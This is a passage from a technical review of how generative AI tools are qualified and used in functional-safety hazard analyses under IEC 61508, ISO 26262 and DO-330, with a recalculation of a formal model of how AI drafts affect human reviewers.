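The draft third edition, as EL-Sayed described it in November 2024, would bring IEC 61508 closer to ISO 26262. The draft combines a tool's impact with how well its user can detect errors and how much the function matters for safety. At the two highest of four safety levels, a tool that can introduce errors would face some requirements even with the best rating for detection, so the promise of careful review would no longer remove them all. The burden would be modest. At a minimum, the company would be expected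 to write a plan for using the tool and keep its user documentation.

The standards are much more demanding for model-written code. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) argues that such code cannot meet any of these three standards. Ladkin counts more than 50 documentation requirements in the software part of IEC 61508 and doubts that anyone would accept a model's statement that it had met them. Because the objection concerns evidence, better code alone would not answer it. It is odd that the standards require so much effort on code but treat lightly the hazard list on which that code's requirements depend.

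### Why a generative model is hard to qualify

Pothon explains that under DO-330, the user writes down the tool's operational requirements, checks that they are complete and relevant, and then tests the tool against them in the environment where the team will use it. For a model that drafts a HARA, the requirement that matters is that it list every hazard, but nobody can test this because nobody has a complete list. A requirement that the model fill in every column is easy to test but has little to do with safety.

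This also makes a malfunction difficult to define. Siddique points out that a plausible but incomplete hazard list does not count as a malfunction under current definitions. The tool has produced a list, and each item in it may be correct. Researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IKS built a hazard-identification tool in which engineers review a system description and requirements before the model proposes hazards. In a limited manufacturing test, described in Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, the tool improved on an off-the-shelf model, but its hazard lists were less complete than those of experts working alone. The researchers list the qualification of such tools among the open questions.

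A generative model can also produce two different hazard lists from the same prompt. A compiler normally gives the same result for the same input and settings, so a passed test remains informative. Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, add that small changes in a prompt's wording can change the output substantially, often unexpectedly. Testing a model therefore estimates how often it is right on prompts like those tested. To be 95% confident that fewer than one row in a hundred is wrong, a tester would have to draw 299 rows at random and find no errors, and experts would have to agree on what counts as an error.

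A record of use takes even longer to build, and a model can change before the record is long enough. EL-Sayed calculates that software aiming at the lowest integrity level in IEC 61508 must run for about 3 million hours without failure to support a target of 1 million hours with 95% confidence. The standard also requires companies to qualify each new version of a support tool, and the FAA's guidance calls for an impact analysis when a previously qualified tool changes. The provider of an online model may update it without telling users, so the tool a company tested in March may not be the one it uses in June. The company can avoid this by staying on one version or running a model on its own computers, but it still has to deal with varying output and the hazards missing from it.

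Some of these difficulties would be smaller if the model only had to do as well as people. Pothon reports that the committee behind DO-330 wanted assurance that tools are at least as dependable as the manual processes they replace. Since human teams also overlook hazards, a model could miss some and still meet that standard. The company would still need to know how many hazards its own engineers miss. It would also have to repeat the comparison for each kind of system, because a tool's classification under ISO 26262 depends on how the project uses it.

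### Rules written for AI tools

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, was the first international document to cover this use of AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards reissued it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report puts AI that engineers use only during development into usage level B1 or B2. B2 applies where the AI cannot make automated decisions about the function under development, which seems to fit a tool whose drafts a person must approve.

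A second scale rates the technology itself by whether it can meet existing safety standards. Class I technology can, Class II can with extra methods, and Class III cannot even with them. According to the report, deep-learning models will probably fall mostly into Classes II and III. The report offers no solution for Class III at any of the levels that cover development tools, because no adequate methods were known when it was published. A company that classifies its drafting model as Class III would therefore not learn from the report how to justify using it.

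A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set actual requirements. Its scope includes using AI to design, develop and verify safety-related functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN. Engineers are to use the specification together with existing functional-safety standards. An annex covers classifying and qualifying AI-based tools. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to the entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. In June, ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a project on using Linux in safety-related systems, still listed 22440 as a draft.

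Siddique criticises the draft annex for treating a model's output as either correct or incorrect and then considering whether people can catch the errors. If the final text keeps this approach, it will fail to cover missing hazards, as the TD1 claim in the HARA example does.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, applies only to high-risk AI systems. It probably does not cover a tool that only drafts a safety analysis, because the tool is not a safety component of the product and drafting such an analysis is not among the high-risk uses the Act lists.

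### Sorting uses by risk

While the standards are unfinished, researchers have proposed ways for companies to decide how much control each use of a model needs. Otten and colleagues sort uses by autonomy and impact. At autonomy level 0, the model only improves what a person wrote. At level 1, an engineer approves each suggestion. At level 2, the model completes a whole task while people monitor it and intervene, and at level 3, nobody checks the output. Impact is low, medium or high, depending on how much harm a wrong output could do.

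The two ratings together determine one of four risk levels. Otten and colleagues give automated requirement generation and design proposals as examples of medium risk. At that level, they want explicit validation before use and a person to confirm that each result is correct and traceable. A model-written HARA would have high impact, because the ratings in it determine how much testing follows. Its autonomy level is less clear. An engineer who considers each row as the model proposes it is working at level 1, while one who receives 200 finished rows is closer to level 2. Use of the same tool can shift from level 1 towards level 2 when a deadline approaches.

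Otten and colleagues compare autonomy with controllability in ISO 26262 because autonomy reflects how far a person can intervene or correct the model. But people intervene only if they notice that something is wrong. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, SAE World Congress, April 2026) adds a third dimension relevant to this problem, the observability of the artefact that the model produces. Its IAO taxonomy classifies uses by impact, autonomy and observability.

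Observability distinguishes cases that the other two ratings, impact and autonomy, would treat alike. Suppose a model writes a braking routine and a hazard list for the same car, and an engineer must approve both. Impact is high for both, and autonomy is the same. The engineer can run the routine in a simulator and see the car stop too late, but cannot test the hazard list this way to find a missing row. On this reading, the hazard list needs stronger safeguards than the code, the reverse of how IEC 61508 seems to treat them.

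Thomas and Wagner also compare the safeguards for language models with those for older engineering automation, and propose guidelines for responsible use. They warn against both relying too much on the tools and rejecting them without good reason. A team that refuses to look at a model's suggestions may miss a hazard that the model would have found.

### Qualifying the workflow

Siddique proposes that companies and assessors qualify the whole workflow by which people and the AI tool produce an analysis. The proposal is based on a formal model in which the order of work affects how many hazards a team finds, even with the same people and the same tool. An assessor who sees only the finished analysis cannot tell how the team produced it.

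Under the proposal, an assessor would establish who worked first on each part of the analysis and what the others had seen before they started. If the model wrote first, the company would have to show that the model performs well enough on comparable tasks. The assessor would also trace where the entries came from, since an analysis in which people only edited the model's failure modes can hardly be more complete than the model's own list. These checks require records that a finished HARA does not normally contain, such as the original draft and the notes engineers made before they saw it.

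*Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes* (Zafar, 2025) applies STPA to the use of language models in safety work. Zafar analyses the tool's behaviour and its interaction with people, and uses the results to propose validation practices and training for engineers. Zafar adds that the effectiveness of these practices and training in real settings still needs empirical study.

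ISO 26262 already qualifies the workflow in part, because the TD rating concerns the process around the tool. A carmaker could support its TD1 claim today with the results of a planted-error test. But the rating does not depend on whether an engineer analysed the system before reading the draft or started from the draft. It also concerns malfunctions, which do not include a plausible but incomplete list.

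A practical problem with qualifying workflows is that they change at least as easily as tools. A new reviewer may be less experienced, or a manager may cut the review from a week to an afternoon. An update to the model can also invalidate the reviewers' test results, since reviewers who learned to spot one version's typical mistakes may miss those of the next. For workflows in which the model writes first, Siddique derives a pass mark based on the minimum share of safety issues that the model must find. But the values used to illustrate it do not come from measurements of safety work, and the formal model holds them constant, although Siddique expects them to shift as engineers gain experience.

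## How engineers and models divide the work in codesign prototypes

Researchers have built prototypes that divide a safety analysis in advance between the engineer and the model, and they call this shared work codesign. Geissler, Roscher and Trapp (2024) write in *Concept-Guided LLM Agents for Human-AI Safety Codesign* that humans must "understand and take responsibility for" a model's suggestions. Their prototype is an agent, a program in which a language model can call other software. The model handles the conversation, and conventional tools do the calculations.

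### How the agent works

The test case is a simplified automated driving system, which the engineer describes as a graph. Each component is a node, and arrows show which components feed data to others. Every node can fail on its own or because of faults in its inputs. For example, the image processor becomes faulty if at least two of its three cameras do. Where the graph gives no such rule, a node becomes faulty only if all its inputs do.

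The engineer's modelling software exports the graph as XML, a file format for machines. Geissler and colleagues convert it into a plain list of nodes, arrows and rules, because the model made fewer mistakes with text closer to ordinary language. The agent then handles a question in five steps:

1. The model sorts the question into one of four categories: a general safety question, an analysis of the system, a request for ways to tolerate faults, or something else.
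2. Further choices narrow down the task. Each gives the model only two to four options, with about ten handwritten examples per option.
3. The model rewrites the question as a precise task for the tool that belongs to the chosen option.
4. The tool does the calculation or looks up the information.
5. The model turns the result into a reply.

The choices are this narrow because an agent free to choose among several tools easily picked the wrong one. The tools work out how a fault spreads, trace a "critical path", add a copy of a component, and find single points of failure, which are components whose failure alone disables the system.

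Fraunhofer IKS, where the three researchers work, takes the same approach in its Safety Companion, an assistant for developers. In *Interview with Mario Trapp and Florian Geissler*, Trapp told Hengl that the person responsible for a system's safety must always check whether the risk is low enough, but can hardly do this by hand now that systems are so complex. He added that a chatbot's answers are often not easy to check. Conventional tools make the calculations more trustworthy, but someone still has to check the input graph and the resulting reply.

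### Checking the published answers

Geissler and colleagues published the agent's replies to five questions, so readers can review them as an engineer would. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is long out of date, and a current model would probably avoid some of its mistakes.

One question was what happens if two radars and the motion sensor (IMU) have faults. The reply lists four faulty components, the three in the question and the signal processor. The signal processor's failure is the actual finding, because the tool derived it from the other three faults, but the reply presents it as just another faulty part. It then warns in general terms of "degraded performance" without addressing whether the car can still drive, which an engineer would want to know. The list suggests that it can, since the fault spreads no further than the signal processor.

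The reply about the critical path lists twelve components, described as having the "longest duration". That is what the term means in project planning, but the tool computes a shortest path, and the graph as Geissler and colleagues describe it contains no durations. The list is also alphabetical and includes two cameras, a lidar, GPS and the IMU, whereas a path would run from one sensor to the vehicle's controls. It looks more like a set of components that together are enough to keep the car driving, since the image processor needs two working cameras and the list has exactly two.

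The user then asked for the critical path given the earlier faults. The new list replaces the IMU with a velocity sensor, which makes sense, but it also replaces camera 2 with camera 3, although no camera had failed. Perhaps the cameras are interchangeable. According to the reply, the four faulty components can still affect the path, even though none of them is on it.

The reply about single points of failure is more convincing. It names six components: the path planner, vehicle controller, map, sensor fusion, collision avoidance and GPS. All six appear in both earlier lists, as they should if each list is a set of components that keeps the car driving.

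When the user asked how to make the system safer, the agent proposed adding a copy of the sensor fusion component, which combines the data from cameras, radar and lidar. That leaves five of the six single points of failure in place, and the reply mentions none of them as a remaining problem. Suppose that each of the six fails on 1 trip in 10,000, independently of the others. The benefit of the copy then depends on how often both copies fail together:

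| Sensor fusion | Trips in 10,000 on which the system fails |
|---|---|
| One copy | 6 |
| Two copies that fail independently | 5.0001 |
| Two copies, one failure in ten affects both | 5.1 |
| Two copies, every failure affects both | 6 |

With these invented numbers, even perfect independence removes only a sixth of the risk. Sensor fusion is largely software, so the true figure may be closer to the last row, as with the two identical braking computers. The proposal also has a gap because, according to the reply, a failed sensor fusion component could send incorrect data to the path planner. If two copies disagree, the path planner can't determine which is right, so the engineer would need a third copy for a majority vote or some other check.

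The tool could find the shared fault if an engineer added a node for the fusion software to the graph, connected it to both copies, and set the rule so that a fault in it disables both. The tool should then report the software as a single point of failure. But the engineer has to think of the shared fault first. Tan (2026) points out in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* that a checking tool can be sound relative to a formal description that misses part of what the engineers require.

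### Who writes first

Later prototypes differ most in how much the model writes before the engineer makes a decision. In Fraunhofer IKS's Hazard Identification Tool, the model drafts even the system description and requirements from the engineer's short account, and the engineer corrects them before the tool identifies any hazards. The tool also retrieves safety documents for the model to use. It has the model write an imaginary document that would suit the query, then searches for real documents that resemble it.

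The early checkpoint makes some omissions easier to notice. If the description of a robot cell leaves out the cleaner who enters at night, an engineer has a fair chance of seeing this in a one-page description, but much less chance of working it out from a list of eighty hazards that never mentions cleaning. At the later checkpoint, Fraunhofer IKS expects engineers to remove duplicates and flag irrelevant entries, which they can do by reading the list. They can also extend the list, but to do so they need to think of hazards that aren't on it.

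The institute's HARA assistant, AS-PHALT, adds a step in which the model proposes ratings for severity, exposure, probability and the chance of avoiding harm, and the tool calculates a safety integrity level from them. In *Mind the Economic Safety Gap*, Kreutz, Drabek and Beck describe a prototype of such an assistant that lets engineers question the output and ask for corrections. They warn against relying on it too much and recommend improving an analysis over several rounds instead of generating a complete one, although their first round still starts from a machine draft. They also hope the assistant will make companies less dependent on individual expertise. That hope is hard to reconcile with their requirement that a safety engineer always verify the results, because a company with little expertise has nobody to do it well.

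Engineers using LASAR, another HARA assistant, make many small decisions. Hillen, Helten and Reich (2024), in *Towards LLM-augmented Situation Space Analysis for the Hazard and Risk Assessment*, considered the model's results too unreliable for a safety document, so they wanted to keep engineers involved in each decision. The work starts from a catalogue of driving situations. According to Fraunhofer IESE's *Unlocking Automotive Safety*, the model sorts these into relevant and irrelevant, and the engineer checks the sorting. For each hazard in a relevant situation, the model then proposes severity, exposure and controllability, with reasons and real-world examples. The engineer changes or approves each proposal, and the tool enters the result in the HARA table.

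The model's sorting of situations into relevant and irrelevant deserves more careful review than its ratings. If the model proposes C2 where C3 is correct, the engineer can see the rating and the argument for it, and dispute them. If it wrongly sorts "towing a trailer downhill" as irrelevant, nobody will rate that situation unless the engineer reads the rejected situations as carefully as the accepted ones, which would take back some of the time the tool saves.

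Raeisdanaei and colleagues doubt that a model can reason about severity as LASAR requires. They think models are better suited to identifying what can go wrong, so their STPA tool uses the model to suggest unsafe control actions and loss scenarios. One argument for this choice is that an engineer can dismiss a far-fetched scenario in a minute, while a severity rating that is too low reduces later testing. However, engineers can easily overlook scenarios the model fails to suggest, so their own additions matter more in this tool than their dismissals.

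Shentu and Trapp (2026), in *Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI*, leave the first draft to the engineer. Their assistant suggests new causes for an existing fault tree, which they illustrated with a lane-keeping system at a 2025 workshop. They consider it essential that the analyst drive the work. For the earlier open-throttle fault tree, such an assistant might suggest that the status signal arrives late over the car's network. The engineer, having already thought through the other causes, would then have to judge this one. The tree would still lack any cause that both the engineer and the assistant had missed. Engineers could also take turns with the model in conversation, which Diemert and Weber call co-hazard analysis in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023).

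| Tool | First draft | What the engineer decides | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geissler's agent | Engineer's system graph | Whether to accept answers and changes | Updated graph |
| Hazard Identification Tool | Model, from a short account | Description and requirements, then hazards | Reviewed description and hazard list |
| LASAR | Model | Relevance of situations, then each rating | HARA table |
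| Shentu and Trapp's assistant | Engineer's fault tree | Each added cause | Extended tree |

The order in which the engineer and the model work affects what the engineer's approval means. In Shentu and Trapp's arrangement, a saved copy of the original tree shows what the engineer thought of without the model. A HARA table of approved ratings does not show whether the engineer would have chosen them independently.

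### What the tools record

The STPA tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* keeps the most thorough record. It logs every call to the model with the time, the settings and a hash of the prompt and response. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if the text does. A separate file identifies the model, the system description and the instructions for each run. By default, the tool stores only the hashes rather than the full text. An auditor with a copy of a prompt can check that it matches the one the engineer used, but nobody can recover a lost prompt from its hash. The tool can also store the full text, which would be better for a company that may have to show a court how it produced a hazard list.

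The same tool blocks PDF creation and email while its automatic checks report errors. The eight checks cover problems such as vague wording, passive voice, unverified standards and missing links between entries. The engineer can override the block by writing a justification, which goes into the record, but the tool accepts any text, even the single word "deadline". The checks also cannot verify that a well-worded hazard is true.

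For each control action, the tool creates an entry for every STPA type of unsafe action, which prevents the model from skipping a type. The model must either describe the danger or explain why there is none. But the model also writes the control structure, and if it leaves out the driver, the tool creates no entries for anything the driver does. In Raeisdanaei and colleagues' tool, the engineers draw the control structure themselves, so they can notice a missing driver before the model starts.

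Some designers require a person to approve everything the model suggests. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes an assistant that uses aviation incident reports to suggest hazard scenarios. An expert reviews, classifies and accepts each scenario before it enters a certification document. The model formally makes no decisions, but in practice its output determines which scenarios the expert sees.

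Tan distinguishes two arrangements that are both treated as human approval. In one, an authorised person produces the work with advice from the model, while in the other, the model produces the work and an authorised person decides whether to accept it. Tan's framework assigns each unit of a project one of these or another arrangement, such as an automatic check or no AI, and records what happens if the evidence is insufficient. Tan stresses that a recorded acceptance does not show that the work is correct.

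Tan tried the framework on the structural analysis of part of a wing, divided into 17 units. A model wrote the program that generates the shape, and the result passed all 23 automatic checks on the first attempt. The calculated stresses were also favourable, but did not count as a pass. Tan had decided in advance to require evidence that the results would stay stable on a finer grid, and that evidence was too weak for some of the criteria, so these went to an engineer for judgement. A hazard analysis could use a similar rule, such as requiring an engineer who can't tell whether a proposed hazard applies to ask a colleague before accepting or deleting it.

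### An early comparison of three schemes

In 2023, Qi and colleagues compared three ways of using ChatGPT for STPA. They chose two systems that experts had already analysed, one for automatic emergency braking and one that adjusts electricity use to relieve the grid. In the one-off scheme, the experts asked for the whole analysis at once. In the recurring simplex scheme, they asked for one step at a time without correcting the answers. In the recurring duplex scheme, they reworked each answer before moving to the next step.

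| Scheme | Exchanges | Expert skill | Hazards and causes found | Published unsafe braking actions matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off | 1 | None | Partial | 2 of 4 |
| Recurring simplex | 5 to 6 | Little | Partial | 3 or 4 of 4 |
| Recurring duplex | 5 to 6, with expert analysis | Much | Comprehensive | 4 of 4 |

The one-off analysis missed braking that was unnecessary, too long or too short. The result for recurring simplex is uncertain because the study is inconsistent. Its diagrams show the scheme covering everything in the published analyses, but the detailed discussion matches only three of the four braking actions, and the summary rates the scheme as partial.

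The recurring duplex scheme did best, and Qi and colleagues concluded that close collaboration may outperform experts alone. The comparison does not separate ChatGPT's contribution from the experts'. For the braking system, ChatGPT's control structure lacked a power supply and a separate driver display, and the experts added both. For the electricity system, one unsafe action in the experts' final list matches the published analysis word for word but was not in ChatGPT's draft. Whoever edited the list had presumably read that analysis. If so, reproducing its entries is weak evidence that the scheme works.

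The experts' editing also removed a valid hazard. ChatGPT had suggested that the brakes might not release after the danger had passed, which in STPA terms is a control action that lasts too long. The experts' reworked list omits this and adds brake wear from overly frequent use. Qi and colleagues still counted braking for too long or too short as covered by matching it to an entry about too much or too little force, a loose comparison that hid the omission.

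These results come from one early version of ChatGPT, and today's models would probably miss less in a single request. Two independent teams validated the results, but they still had to interpret whether two differently worded hazards were the same. A new study would still have trouble separating the experts' contribution from the model's unless it included a group of experts who worked without a model for the same amount of time.

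### Testing the tool and testing the reviewer

These prototypes show that the arrangements are feasible. In every example Geissler and colleagues published, the agent identified the task and called the intended tool. They tested it on sample questions, without users, so the tests don't show how many engineers would have objected to the "longest duration". Fraunhofer IKS's *AS-PHALT* presents that assistant as a proof of concept, and Kreutz and colleagues were still working with companies to evaluate how useful their prototype was.

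Engineers tried LASAR in a small case study and found the model's reasons and proposed ratings helpful. Fraunhofer IESE adds that they felt more confident in the quality of the HARA. Their confidence is not useful evidence without a measurement of that quality, because a persuasive argument for a wrong rating could also make them more confident.

Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson (2026) tested their tool's reliability more extensively in *DUCTILE*. Their agent prepares data for structural analysis at GKN Aerospace, which makes jet engine parts. As in Geissler's design, verified software does the engineering calculations, but here the model also writes code to process the data. The researchers gave the agent input with unexpected formats, units, names and methods, and it produced correct results in ten independent runs. Two engineers with different styles of supervision also used it. The researchers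 warn that if the agent takes over the routine work, engineers may be left with an exhausting supervisory role.

Ten correct runs are good evidence that the agent can do this task, but the engineers had no wrong results to catch. The researchers could test the engineers too by planting errors, as a carmaker might to support a TD1 rating. With Geissler's agent, they could, for example, delete GPS from the list of single points of failure.

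## A formal model of how AI drafts affect reviewers

These prototypes differ most in whether the engineer or the machine works first. In March 2026, Siddique published a formal model of this choice. Siddique claims that reading a machine's draft narrows what an engineer then considers, and calls this effect the competence shadow.

For example, an engineer who builds the open-throttle fault tree from scratch may think of the network delay, while one who receives the finished tree is more likely to check only the branches already in it.

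### Four ways a draft can weaken a review

Siddique divides the effect into four mechanisms and gives each a factor between 0 and 1, where 1 means no loss. The symbols here are simpler than Siddique's.

| Mechanism | Symbol | What the factor measures | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | f | Share of possible failures the reviewer can still think of | 0.8 |
| Attention | a | Share of effort left for the reviewer's own search | 0.3 |
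| Self-doubt | s | Share of findings the engineer keeps when the model's output disagrees | 0.7 |
| Time pressure | t | Share of the normal time available | 0.6 |

Time pressure comes from managers. When an AI model drafts an analysis in minutes, managers have a reason to cut the schedule, say from 40 hours to 24. The finished document doesn't show what the engineers missed, so Siddique expects managers to cut the schedule again.

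Siddique chose the values to fit research on automation bias in other fields. Nobody has measured them in safety engineering.

### The result for draft-then-review

Suppose a system has 100 safety issues worth finding. An engineer with enough time and no AI would find 85 of them, and the AI finds 65. Let h = 0.85 and m = 0.65 be these shares.

In draft-then-review, the reviewer starts with the model's 65 issues and, by assumption, keeps them all. That leaves 35 to find. Without a draft, the engineer would find 85% of those, about 30. The first three mechanisms reduce this ability by a combined factor c:

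c = f × a × s = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168

Time pressure reduces it further, so the chance that the reviewer finds an issue missing from the draft is

c × t × h = 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.086

The expected share of issues in the final analysis, Q, is what the model found plus what the reviewer adds:

Q = m + (1 − m) × c × t × h = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 = 0.68

The reviewer adds only three issues to the model's 65. The team ends up with 68, whereas the engineer alone would have found 85.

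Siddique also introduces the mechanisms one at a time:

| Mechanisms included | Share of issues found |
|---|---|
| None | 0.948 |
| Framing | 0.888 |
| Framing and attention | 0.721 |
| Framing, attention and self-doubt | 0.700 |
| All four | 0.680 |

Time pressure appears to matter least here only because it is applied last. The factors multiply, so the last one has little left to reduce. If time pressure were applied first, it would lower the result from 0.948 to 0.829, below the 0.85 of an unhurried engineer working alone. So a 40% cut in the schedule would be enough to make the analysis worse than that engineer's, even if the draft had no influence on the reviewer's thinking.

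### Three other arrangements

In independent analysis, engineers and the model each analyse the system without seeing the other's work, and the team merges the results. The new symbols in the formula are k, the number of engineers; r, the share of issues that people and the model tend to miss together; and b, the chance that everyone misses such an issue.

Q = 1 − r × b − (1 − r) × (1 − h)ᵏ × (1 − m)

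With r = 0.3, b = 0.4 and three engineers, this gives 0.88. Almost all of the shortfall from 1 comes from the shared blind spot, r × b, which Siddique sets at 0.12.

In another arrangement, the model does only auxiliary tasks, such as work that mainly requires knowledge of standards, and the engineers do the analysis itself. The risk is that a task looks auxiliary but isn't, as with LASAR's sorting of driving situations. If x is the chance of such a mistake and y the share of issues it affects, then

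Q = h × (1 − x × y) = 0.85 × (1 − 0.03 × 0.5) = 0.84

The result cannot exceed h, because the model adds no findings. The benefit is the time saved, which Siddique puts at 30% of the auxiliary work.

In the human-first arrangement, the engineer completes an analysis and the model then suggests additions, as in Shentu and Trapp's fault tree assistant. The model may follow the structure of the engineer's analysis too closely and so miss a share w of what it would otherwise find. The engineer also accepts only a share v of the model's correct suggestions.

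Q = h + (1 − h) × v × (1 − w) × m = 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.90

### Recalculating on equal terms

Some of the published figures do not follow from the formulas, and others rest on unequal comparisons.

Siddique gives 0.74 as the lowest model quality at which draft-then-review does as well as the engineer alone. Setting Q equal to h and solving for m gives

m = h × (1 − c × t) / (1 − c × t × h) = 0.85 × 0.899 / 0.914 = 0.84

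A model that finds 74% of the issues would lead to an analysis with 76% of them, well short of 85%. A company that used the printed threshold would accept a model that makes its analyses worse. Siddique also suggests using the formula to set a minimum review time. With these values, a reviewer of the 0.65 draft would need about 160 hours instead of the normal 40, more than any realistic schedule would allow.

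The number of people differs as well. Independent analysis has three engineers in the published comparison, while draft-then-review has one. With one engineer, the formula for independent analysis gives

1 − 0.12 − 0.7 × 0.15 × 0.35 = 0.84

With three reviewers who miss issues independently, draft-then-review rises to

0.65 + 0.35 × (1 − 0.914³) = 0.73

The figure of 0.84 cannot be right, because the engineer alone finds 0.85 of the issues and the merged list contains everything the engineer found. The formula adds the shared blind spot to the engineer's 15% of misses, which should already include it. With the assumed r and b, an engineer could find at most about 78% of the issues alone, which contradicts h = 0.85. The true figure for one engineer must lie between 0.85, if the model finds nothing new, and 1.

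Time is also unequal. Siddique says that time pressure still applies to the engineer's initial analysis in the human-first arrangement, but the formula leaves it out. At t = 0.85, the value Siddique considers typical for independent analysis, the engineer finds 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72 of the issues before seeing the model's suggestions, and the total is

0.72 + 0.28 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.81

In the next table, every arrangement has one engineer and the same share of the normal time. The values still come from the published formulas, including the flawed one for independent analysis, but with h reduced in proportion to the time.

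| Arrangement | Published | Full time | 85% of the time | 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Draft-then-review | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Independent analysis | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| AI for auxiliary tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Human-first | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Human-first is clearly better than draft-then-review when engineers have enough time, but it loses its advantage when they have less than about 63% of the time they need (25 hours out of 40). Hurried engineers miss a lot in their initial analysis, and the AI's suggestions don't make up for it.

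The case against draft-then-review therefore depends on why the engineer is short of time. If managers cut the schedule because the model drafts quickly, the fair comparison is with an unhurried engineer working alone, who finds 0.85, and the draft has made things worse. If the schedule was going to be 24 hours anyway, the engineer alone would find only 0.51, and even an uncritical review of the draft is an improvement.

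The human-first formula also omits self-doubt, although Siddique says it still affects engineers when they revise their analysis. If engineers deleted 30% of the findings that they had listed but the model had not, human-first would fall from 0.90 to 0.81 even with full time. A company can prevent this by saving the first analysis and requiring a reason for every deletion.

Siddique's main warning still holds after these corrections. If a draft contains 65% of the issues, the reviewer has to find 57% of the rest to reach 0.85, which is two-thirds of the share the same engineer would find without a draft. A reviewer whose detection rate falls by more than a third, for any mix of reasons, does worse than by working alone. Human-first also keeps a limited advantage, because an engineer who has the usual time and deletes no valid findings cannot end up with fewer issues by looking at a model's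 suggestions afterwards. The same is true of independent analysis under the same conditions. Neither guarantee depends on any assumed factor, but the published ranking of these two arrangements does.

### Other simplifications

The model assumes that reviewers keep every correct entry and catch every wrong one. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They caught omissions at about the same rate. If safety engineers did equally well on omissions, the result for draft-then-review would be 0.74 to 0.77, above Siddique's 0.68 but below 0.85. Q counts only the issues found, so it would not reflect the wrong entries that reviewers missed.

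The model also makes the simplifying assumption that half the time yields half the findings. People usually find the obvious issues first, so the last hours of a search yield less than the first ones. If each hour instead found the same fraction of the issues not yet found, an engineer who finds 85% with full effort would find 29%, rather than 15%, with the 18% of effort left by attention and time pressure (0.3 × 0.6). Draft-then-review would rise only from 0.68 to 0.71, but the same correction would raise the figure for a hurried engineer in the human-first arrangement much more.

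The model also uses the same factor values for every reviewer. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without a computer aid. The aid helped those who were less good at telling cancers from healthy tissue and hindered those who were better at it. If AI drafts affect safety engineers in a similar way, an average factor could hide the harm to a company's best reviewers.

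### When people and models miss different things

A simpler argument leads to a much more favourable conclusion. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, objects to a test of laboratory safety whose designers judged models unsafe because they identified less than 70% of the hazards. Radpour points out that a tool which catches two hazards in three is useless only if the person using it catches none. If the two miss hazards independently, their miss rates multiply. For a researcher who finds 80% of the hazards and a model that finds 70%, the chance that both miss one is

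0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

Together they find 94%. A tired researcher who finds 50% on a night shift gains even more, because the pair would still find 85%.

With Siddique's values, the same calculation gives 1 − 0.15 × 0.35 = 0.948, the figure for draft-then-review before any mechanism applies. Radpour's argument is therefore the special case of Siddique's formula in which the draft does not affect the reviewer and there is no time pressure. The argument applies better when a model checks a person's finished work than when the model writes the draft. Radpour accepts that correlated errors are the most dangerous, as when people defer to a wrong output.

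Errors can also be correlated without any deference, because some hazards are hard for everyone. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, modelled radiologists who use software to find signs of breast cancer. They add a correction to the product of the two average miss rates:

chance that both miss = person's miss rate × machine's miss rate + covariance

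The covariance is positive if the person and the machine tend to have trouble with the same cases. The following invented numbers keep Radpour's averages but divide the hazards into ordinary and subtle ones:

| Hazards | Share of all hazards | Person misses | Model misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Subtle | 20% | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 30% | 10% |

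Within each row, the person and the model fail independently. But overall they both miss 10% of the hazards, not the 6% expected if their failures were independent overall, and most of those hazards are subtle. If the model missed everything the person missed, they would both miss 20% and the model would add nothing. The covariance can also be negative. Strigini and colleagues note that a machine that is good at exactly the cases people find hard can be very useful, even if it does much worse on the rest.

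Adding a second model as a checker may not help much. Kim and colleagues, whom Tan cites, found that errors were substantially correlated across more than 350 language models, and highly correlated among the larger, more accurate ones, even when they came from different providers. According to *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), as two checkers become more alike, the chance that both miss an error approaches the chance that one alone does.

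Because people and models learn differently, Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expects a human reviewer's errors to be less correlated with a model's than a second model's errors are. Ghanem adds that reviewers easily lose this independence if they read the model's verdict before forming their own view. In these terms, the competence shadow is a correlation that the workflow creates. With Siddique's values, draft-then-review misses 32% of the issues, about six times the 5% expected if the errors were independent.

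### If the model improves

In Siddique's formula, draft-then-review can never find fewer issues than the model alone, so it gains most from a better model. Human-first gains much less because only 49% of the model's potential additions get through (0.7 × 0.7). If the other factors stay at their published values, draft-then-review overtakes human-first once the model finds about 91% of the issues. When the model finds 95%, draft-then-review reaches 0.95 and human-first 0.92. If engineers in both arrangements have 85% of their normal time, draft-then-review overtakes human-first once the model finds about 81%.

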